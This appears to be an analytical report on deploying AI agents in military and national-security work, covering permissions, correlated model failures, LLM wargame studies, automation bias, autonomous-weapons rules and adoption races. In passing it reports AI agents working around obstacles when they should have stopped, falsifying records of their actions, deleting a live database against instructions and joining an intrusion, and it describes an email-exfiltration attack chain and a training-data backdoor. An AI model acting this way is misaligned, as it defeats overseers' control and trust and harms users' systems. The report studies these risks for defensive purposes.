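Suppose the supply agent can only recommend routes. It saves the officer two hours on each closure, and a bad recommendation wastes an afternoon. If it can also charter aircraft, it saves six hours because nobody has to make the bookings, but one error can cost $60,000. If it can also correct the stock database, it saves the depot time too, but a wrong entry can misdirect parts at every base that uses it. Each new permission increases the damage an error can do, even though the agent is no more likely to make one.

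An agent can also combine its permissions. An agent with access to five systems has 10 possible pairs to connect (5 × 4 / 2), while one with access to 20 has 190. Many of the benefits come from these connections, such as matching a shipping delay with a shortage at a depot, but so do many of the dangers. An agent that reads outsiders' email, sees confidential stock records and can send messages has everything an attacker needs to steal the records by email. Removing any one of these permissions would block that theft.

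One remedy is to split the job between two agents. The first could read the carriers' messages and pass on only a price and a delivery date, in a fixed format, to the second, which sees the stock records. This would block a planted instruction, but it would also block a genuine warning that the port's crane was broken, unless the designers had included a field for it. Splitting jobs this way therefore sacrifices some of an agent's ability to deal with the unexpected.

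The Philadelphia tip illustrates a similar choice about instructions. Anthropic gave the model a list of forbidden actions, and the list had a gap. A list of permitted actions is safer, since anything its author forgot stays forbidden. But it also stops the agent whenever a job needs a harmless step that nobody foresaw. Staff will press for exceptions, and after a year the agent may again be allowed to do almost anything.

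Even carefully set permissions can fail, because people work around them. In NordLayer's second case, a company had blocked its AI assistant's connection to some internal documents. An employee, who may only have wanted to save time, asked whether another type of access would work. It did, and the assistant read the documents.

### When many agents share a model

If ten offices use agents built on the same model, one flaw can affect them all at once, whereas agents built on unrelated models will mostly fail on different days. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. The ten offices will average one failure every ten days in either case. But the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or practically zero, if the failures are independent, and 1% if they always have the same cause, which means about three or four times a year on average.

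The difference matters because organisations rely on one another as backups. When one depot's system is down, another can take its orders, and when one bank's payments stop, customers can use another. A country can cope much more easily with a failure somewhere every ten days than with three or four days a year when nothing works.

Real failures lie between these extremes, because much depends on each office's data and tools. Several things push them towards the worse extreme. A developer can update a model for all its customers at once. An attacker who finds a message that hijacks one agent can send it to every agent that runs on the same model. Users can also lose access to a supplier's model, as Pentagon units did when the dispute with Anthropic left them without the only model approved for their classified network.

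Checking is also weaker when agents share a model. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of cases and a second agent, which reviews its work, misses 1% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, one case in 10,000 slips through. If the reviewer runs on the same model and shares half of the first agent's blind spots, it misses about half of the errors, and one case in 200 slips through. That is 50 times as many, and the organisation's chart would not show the difference.

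The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this concern. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the next. Nearly all of the agents already on the board joined within hours. Some agents refused, which shows that copies do not always act alike. They had read different messages and were at different points in their tasks.

Buying from several developers would help, but less than one might expect from the number of suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, yet both found models that worked around obstacles when they should have stopped. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text, so their models may share flaws that customers cannot see.

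Different models can also depend on the same ordinary software. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. An organisation using agents from three companies could have been exposed to the same flaw through all three.

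Relying on one widely used model has advantages. A developer that repairs the model protects all its customers at once, and a large developer can afford more testing than five small ones. An office that runs three models also has to learn three sets of weaknesses and retest three agents after each update. For letters and meeting notes, one good model is probably the better choice, because a failure does little harm. For payments, hospital records or air defence, where the backup has to work when the main system fails, it makes more sense to pay for a second model from another developer, or to keep people who can do the job by hand.

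## Could agents start or widen a war?

An agent can make war more likely without controlling a weapon. Suppose two navies are watching each other in a disputed strait, and each uses agents to sort reports and draft options. Agents could start a war there, or widen one, in four ways:

- *A biased recommendation.* One side's agent favours force, and tired officers accept its advice.
- *A misread signal.* An agent mistakes an exercise for an attack, or the other side mistakes an agent's error for a deliberate act.
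- *An automated chain reaction.* Each side's system responds to the other's before people can step in.
- *Lower exposure.* Leaders take a risk that they would have refused if it had put their own sailors in danger.

No agent is publicly known to have set off an armed clash, so the evidence comes from simulations, experiments and older machines. It shows weaknesses in the models' advice and in people's ability to check it, but nobody can reliably estimate the risk of war from it.

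### Crisis games between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study, but it is now mainly of historical interest. In each run, one language model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations.

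GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. In the neutral situation, where no country had yet attacked another, nuclear actions made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices, an average of 1.2 in each simulated fortnight. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4-Base's stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their forces, and some runs escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not predict.

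Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, because the countries were simplified and different instructions might have changed the results. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base still matters, since anyone who adapts an open-weight model can weaken its safety training.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, responded to a hypothetical crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for only ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

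The models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese boats more often. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to any model's choices, so these models would have been poor guides to how a cautious or a reckless government might act. The game had no correct answer, however, so a model that disagreed with the experts wasn't necessarily wrong.

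In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

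GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In its four open-ended games against other models, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game. In its eight games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause. Even so, a model that seems cautious in testing might give very different advice to an officer who tells it that the government faces a deadline.

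Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They asked eight models for advice on 151 invented situations, 76 of them about escalation, and repeated every question five times. The study comes from CSIS and Scale AI, which has military products of its own, though the results do little to promote them.

In the escalation questions, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for another Chinese model, GLM. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get different advice. In otherwise identical situations, models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising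 the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because they count different things:

| Study | Size | What it counted | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations | Actions | 0 to 0.2% for models with safety training, about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
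| Payne | 21 games | Games in which either side used at least tactical nuclear weapons | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | about 380,000 answers in all | Answers to escalation questions | under 2% |

A low chance of nuclear use in each decision can add up to a high chance over a whole crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^32).

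The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the remaining gap. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. Payne can fairly reply that the rules did not dictate the outcome, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon.

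### What a better test would need

Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this restraint. These games may be realistic in that respect, even though no one can die in them, because a model that advised a real president would also have nothing to lose.

They are less realistic about the conditions in which a model would be used. A government can call an ally, request another satellite picture or offer a private deal, and its officials can reject the model's advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions. A model may also behave differently if it treats a crisis as only a game. It can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, as when Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was a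 simulation.

A better test of an agent's advice would give the same crisis to two groups of experienced officers, only one of which had an agent, and compare their decisions. The agent would need the instructions, documents and tools that a real headquarters would give it. The officers should be free to propose any action, and the scoring should not reward escalation for its own sake. None of the four studies tested advice in this way.

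Detecting rare failures would still require many runs. If an agent recommended a disastrous attack in one crisis out of 1,000, a test of 21 games would probably miss it. Testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without such a recommendation to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. They can't assemble enough officers for that many runs, so they would have to combine a small human experiment with a large automated one.

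### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Payne's game also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that caused the accident knew it was unintended. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is between 40% and 80%. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents, which had made them seem more dangerous to the opponent than they were.

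Payne invented the accident rates, but the problem is real. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that it was responsible. If a military laboratory's agents had broken into a foreign power company instead, the company would have seen an attack from the laboratory's country, and that country's government might have denied it in good faith.

Mistakes that could start a war were possible long before language models. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

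An agent could help an officer in Petrov's position by checking the warning against radar and the record of earlier faults. It could also do harm by combining a faulty satellite reading, a routine bomber flight and an angry speech into a convincing account of an attack. It would be safer if it listed the evidence for and against its conclusion, though an enemy could still plant false evidence.

### When automated systems react to each other

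Suppose each side answers every hostile act with one that is 20% larger. The 20th response is then about 38 times the size of the original act (1.2^20). Leaders have almost three weeks to notice the pattern and stop if staffs take a day over each response, but only 20 minutes if agents take a minute. The shorter time is dangerous because the rule escalates. If each response were 20% smaller than the act before it, the exchange would die out at either speed.

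Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. A joint report by the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructs the "flash crash":

1. An investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other.
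3. This trading raised the volume, so the original program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
4. The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.
5. An automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and most shares were back near their earlier prices within about 20 minutes.

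Each program was following its own rules, and no one had designed any of them to cause a crash. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and researchers still dispute how much each cause mattered.

War lacks the features that ended the crash and limited its damage. No authority can pause two hostile armies the way an exchange can halt all trading at once. Low prices helped end the crash by attracting buyers, but sinking a ship invites retaliation. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash.

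In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. The trading programs already had permission to buy and sell, while most military systems cannot open fire on their own. Ships and aircraft also take hours to move, which gives leaders time to intervene.

The closest parallel is therefore an exchange between cyber agents, which can act within seconds. An agent that only blocks traffic on its own network gives the other side little to react to, but one that strikes back at the apparent attacker can start a chain reaction, especially if it has identified the wrong country. Governments could build in a version of the five-second pause by limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person reviews them. They would be reluctant to do so for missile defence, where a pause could let a missile through.

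### Leaders who risk fewer of their own people

Leaders may use force more readily when it puts fewer of their own people in danger. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" that required approval from Congress, partly because US forces faced little risk of casualties. Agents could extend this effect by letting drones operate with fewer people nearby, or by attacking a network without sending anyone abroad.

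Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response but called it off, saying that the likely deaths of 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the same idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by giving national security professionals similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players showed more restraint when the enemy shot down a drone.

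These effects work in opposite directions. If unmanned forces tripled the number of incidents but halved the chance that each would grow into a war, the overall risk would still rise by half. Nobody has measured either number for AI agents. Leaders could also misjudge how exposed their people are, because an enemy with no pilots to shoot at might attack a base or a power station instead.

Agents used only for staff work would affect this calculation much less, since they replace few people at the front. Their influence is more likely to come through the advice they give.

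### Approving an option in seconds

A person in the loop who approves every attack may still have no time to judge them. Agent Network is supposed to show commanders options within seconds. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a blockade. Many of his advisers at first favoured air strikes, and the delay gave them time to argue.

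Time pressure adds to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, those students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it and the students knew those instruments were completely reliable.

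Suppose an agent gives a headquarters 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If officers accepted bad advice as often as the students did, they would approve about 33 of the 50. Trained officers might do better, but they would face fatigue, danger and less reliable instruments.

Some experience with AI does not necessarily solve the problem. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without improving their ability to judge when it is right.

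A headquarters could reduce the bias by asking officers for their own assessment before they see the agent's. It could also plant errors in exercises and count how many the officers catch. Both methods take time, and the second would work only if officers did not know which cases were tests.

### Can people judge what an agent has already sorted?

A draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models cannot meet this requirement when they combine battlefield data or manage operations in which people may die. According to the paper, the abilities that make these agents useful are also what prevent them from meeting it, and more time for the final decision would not be enough.

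In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent takes the *initiative* by sending a drone for a closer look and deciding whether it needs to ask a person anything. It *interprets* conflicting reports and decides which to believe. It breaks the commander's *goal* into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. Its *memory* affects later judgements. If shade once altered a vehicle's colour on camera, for instance, the agent might accept a less certain match next time.

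By the time the commander sees a recommendation, the agent has made many of the choices that determine which truck the force attacks. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out an alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the missing evidence explains the result. By this standard, human judgment has to help explain why an attack happened, so a commander's final approval isn't enough.

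Davidovic answers three objections:

- *People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent.* They do, but the agent's plans and memory may change so much in use that the designers' intentions no longer explain what it does.
- *People can supervise the agent as it works.* It processes too much information for that, so they would need another AI system to monitor it, and that system would have to interpret events too.
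- *A person still chooses the target.* That person chooses from evidence that the agent has selected.

The Pentagon's published position amounts to a reply to this paper, although the US government set out much of it earlier. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, and that the appropriate amount of judgment varies with the situation. On this view, a commander who approves an operation, limits its area and picks one of the agent's options has exercised judgment. The Pentagon also stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself.

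A defender of agents could add that commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. A general does not watch every hour of drone footage, and an intelligence officer may also leave out something important. But the general can question the officer, who can remember the omission and take responsibility for it. An agent's account of its own work may be less dependable. OpenAI's agents, for example, learned to falsify records of their actions.

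Davidovic argues convincingly that final human approval doesn't prove human control, but less convincingly that useful human judgment is impossible. An agent could show what it discarded, and analysts could check a sample before an attack. That would restore some judgment but slow the operation somewhat. How much analysts could check would depend on the pace of the operation, since a team with two days to study a building can check far more than one with 30 seconds to stop a missile. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends tougher testing and fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret.

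### The rules in late 2026

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing and safeguards against unintended attacks. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it should stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defences, such as those against missiles fired at ships, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

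Lawyers must also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Each new AI model could make an earlier review out of date. An agent that only prepares options may not count as a weapon, so it might not be reviewed at all.

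Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may refer to standing orders rather than a machine.

These promises are strongest on the decision to launch and less clear about an agent that summarises warning data or drafts options. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further than most by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Even that promise might allow an agent to prepare the summary, as long as a person passed it on.

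No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing laws of war apply to them. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

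About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A plan by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations failed for this reason, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

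The convention has produced binding limits before, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside it, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would avoid a veto, but the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons could refuse to join.

A binding treaty might still leave out the agents that worry Davidovic. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An agent that only prepares options for a commander would probably fall outside the treaty, even if the commander had only seconds to decide.

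## When does it pay to move first?

An agent that is risky today may be safer in a year, but an organisation that waits gives up a year of benefits. A simple rule for choosing is to adopt now if:

gain lost by waiting > (chance of failure now − chance of failure later) × cost of a failure

Suppose a ministry can deploy an agent today or test it for six months first. Waiting would lose the ministry 20 units of benefit, measured in money or working hours, but would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%. If a failure does 200 units of damage, waiting avoids an expected loss of 12 (0.06 × 200), so the ministry should deploy now. If a failure does 500 units of damage, waiting avoids an expected loss of 30, so the ministry should wait. The two choices are equally good if a failure does about 333 units of damage.

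Delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to test or improve the agent. A ministry that postponed its agent for six months without testing it would still lose the 20 units, and would gain only any improvements the developer made in that time.

### Paperwork, network defence and targeting

This table applies the rule to three uses, with invented figures.

| Use | Gain lost by waiting | Chance of failure now | Chance of failure later | Cost of a failure | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Better choice |
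|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | 10 | 20% | 10% | 30 | 3 | Adopt now |
| Blocking suspicious traffic | 40 | 10% | 5% | 400 | 20 | Adopt now |
| Proposing targets | 40 | 5% | 3% | 5,000 | 100 | Wait |

The drafting agent fails most often, but a bad draft does little harm if someone reads it before it goes out. In network defence, waiting gives up a lot because attackers already use agents. Whether to wait still depends on what the defence agent is allowed to do. If it could also shut down a hospital's records, a failure might cause a loss of 1,000. Waiting would then avoid an expected loss of 50, which is more than the 40 it would give up.

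The targeting agent fails least often, but its failures can kill civilians or widen a war. Waiting also does less harm in peacetime. If an army were already losing soldiers because it found enemy artillery too slowly, its loss from waiting might be 150 units instead of 40, and it would do better to adopt now.

An organisation can measure the gain from using an agent for paperwork fairly well by giving the same task to teams with and without one. The chance of failure is much harder to estimate, because nobody publishes how many actions agents take without harm. It is even harder to estimate how much waiting would reduce that chance, because this requires comparing today's agent with one that does not exist yet. If a year's delay cut the targeting agent's chance of failure to only 4.5% instead of 3%, the avoided loss would fall from 100 to 25 and the army should adopt now. No existing test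 could reliably detect a difference that small.

Estimates of what the worst failures would cost are also close to guesswork. If one targeting failure in 1,000 led to a war that cost 10 million units, that would add 10,000 to the average cost of a failure, tripling the figure in the table. The rule is therefore most useful for low-stakes work. For targeting, it mainly shows officials what they would have to believe to justify going ahead.

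### Why two cautious rivals may both rush

The gain lost by waiting also depends on what a rival does. Suppose armies A and B are each deciding whether to rush an agent into service or test it first. An army that gets ahead gains 50, and one that falls behind loses 70. An army that rushes also has an expected loss of 30 from failures.

| | B tests first | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −70, B: +20 |
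| A rushes | A: +20, B: −70 | A: −30, B: −30 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests (20 against 0) or rushes (−30 against −70). B faces the same choice, so both rush and lose 30 each, although both would do better if they both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test does not solve it, because each army would gain by breaking its promise unless the other could find out in time to respond.

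The answer changes if testing also benefits the army that does it. Suppose untested agents often crash an army's own networks, lowering its payoff from rushing by 60. An army that rushes alone now ends up with −10, so A should test if it expects B to test. If A expects B to rush, it should still rush, because −60 is better than −70. Reassurance can work here, since each army wants to test if it trusts the other to test. If the crashes lowered the payoff from rushing by more than 70, neither army would rush whatever the other did.

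Some supporters of American leadership in AI argue that safety does benefit the adopter. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, wants the United States to adopt agents rapidly and argues that government agencies are holding back because of security fears. One of his examples is from July 2025, when an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a company's live database against its user's explicit instructions. If agencies delay because they fear incidents like this, better security would speed up adoption.

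A bad accident could also keep an adopter from using agents for years. Egan, Michaels and Withers warn in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that an AI disaster could provoke a public backlash, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did against nuclear power. The comparison is reasonable but somewhat overstated, because American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

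Neither argument removes the dilemma when the damage falls on someone else. An army has a strong reason to test an agent that could crash its own network, but less reason to test for errors that would harm civilians abroad or start a crisis whose damage would fall partly on the other side.

Fear can also make rivals rush when the facts do not justify it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mainly worry that a country might attack the United States to stop it from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI, but they add that the same fear might push governments into reckless development and deployment. In the game, if A believed it would lose 500 by falling behind, it would respond to a rushing rival by rushing too, even if its own failures meant a loss of 400.

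Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If both armies in the game trusted such promises, an army might gain only 20 by getting ahead and lose only 20 by falling behind. Rushing subtracts 30 from an army's payoff, so neither army would then ever benefit from it.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that deters a government today might look trivial once AI has made that government much more powerful, and its leaders or their aims might change. But they argue that even a partly convincing promise might be enough to prevent an attack, because adversaries cannot be sure that an overwhelming lead is possible or that the United States would abuse one.

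### Leading or following closely

The best argument for rapid adoption is that organisations learn by using agents. Staff have to find out which tasks agents do badly, and the reorganisation that produces most of the gains takes years. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report on a survey they conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. One respondent wrote that the military with the "highest learning rate" will outperform others even if its AI is slightly worse. Another argued that the US military will not integrate AI successfully unless it is willing to experience some failures.

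A *fast follower* adopts soon after the leader. It can copy what worked and avoid the leader's mistakes, and it often pays less. It may not be far behind technically either, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in late 2025.

Business history offers some support for moving later. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The companies that became early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. However, those results mostly concern consumer goods, and they may not apply to war, because a military can be defeated before it has time to catch up the way a late company can.

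Followers can also learn only from what leaders reveal. Companies often disclose their agents' accidents weeks or months late and without fully explaining the cause, and armed forces are likely to reveal even less. Downloading a model doesn't give a follower another army's experience of supervising one. And if every country waited, none would make the early mistakes that the others hoped to learn from.

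An organisation can combine the two approaches by preparing early but waiting to delegate work to agents. Clean records, trained staff and a good set of tests carry little risk and are useful whichever model the organisation buys. They also help it catch up faster if a rival's agents turn out to work. The supply office, for example, could merge its stock databases this year but let an agent charter aircraft only after other commands have tried this. This approach suits logistics and administration better than network defence, where an attack may come before the preparations are finished.

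### What national security practitioners think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran their survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

Respondents ranked AI speeding up operational decisions beyond human command and control as the main military risk, and 62% placed it in their top three. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

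Respondents were asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. They were also asked for the highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Among those who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

Only 56 people did so, however, so the 61% represents about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their estimate may have been slightly below their limit. About a quarter of the people who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

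These worries did not produce a clear majority for slowing down either. When asked to weigh speed of development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The institute describes this as a slight tilt towards caution, but the three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to only about three people. When asked about gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59% named slow response, the most common answer.

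The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important issue. All respondents were based in the United States. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so opinions may have changed since. The answers are good evidence that experienced officials take these risks seriously, but weak evidence of how large the risks are.

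### Making speed less dangerous

An organisation can widen an agent's permissions as the agent proves reliable. The supply agent might start by proposing bookings for the officer to approve. After 300 bookings in a row without a serious error, the officer could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%, and could let the agent spend up to $5,000 without asking. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such bookings. These figures hold only if future bookings resemble past ones, so they would not apply in a war that closed half the ports.

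At 20 bookings a day, this method would take 150 days to reach 3,000, but the Pentagon wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their release. The count should restart with each new model, which could behave differently. Army Cyber Command plans to relax its agents' limits step by step, but frequent model changes could leave too little time to gather evidence for each step.

Independent testing can find some problems sooner. About three-quarters of the survey's respondents considered model testing effective against catastrophic risks, the highest share for any measure. But several complained that the government cannot check AI systems itself. Egan and colleagues recommend more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. In June 2026 the president ordered the creation of a voluntary system through which the government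 can examine such models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Even a good tester may miss deliberate sabotage. Mahmood cites an experiment in which researchers planted just 250 documents in the training data of a model with 13 billion parameters, giving it a "backdoor", a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour. Testers will see normal behaviour unless they happen to use the trigger. Mahmood therefore wants the Pentagon to buy only from developers that meet security standards during training. Congress has told the Pentagon to write such standards but, he notes, has set no deadline.

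Making actions reversible reduces the damage from a failure rather than its likelihood. The ministry had reason to wait when a failure would cause a loss of 500. If it could undo half the damage, the loss would be 250, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 15, and the ministry should adopt now. The undo function that the Army wants for Project Griffin would help in the same way. Some actions, such as leaking a secret or firing a missile, can't be undone, and an organisation should be slowest to delegate those.

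An adopter can take most of these measures without waiting for a rival to agree. They would also reduce the losses if both sides rushed. But by making rapid adoption safer, they could encourage an army to give its agents more dangerous work, which would offset some of the benefit.

### Agreements on safety and pace

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The companies promised four layers of oversight for their models:

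- controls that monitor a model during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the results and makes sure that someone fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of the measures later becoming law.

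The companies and the government set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will also aim for their board committees to meet by the January date. It is too early to judge whether the accord works. Even if it does, it covers only how companies build and release models, so an army that gives a well-audited model too many permissions can still cause an accident.

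Other proposals would slow AI development itself. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

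A slower pace would give adopters more time to test each model before the next one replaced it. But a country that slowed down alone would risk the worst position in the race game, testing while its rival rushed. Pacing therefore depends on each side being able to check on the other, which is difficult when a company can keep its best models private for months. Neither proposal has become an international agreement. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

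The United States and China have made more progress on talking to each other. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as both governments confirmed in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

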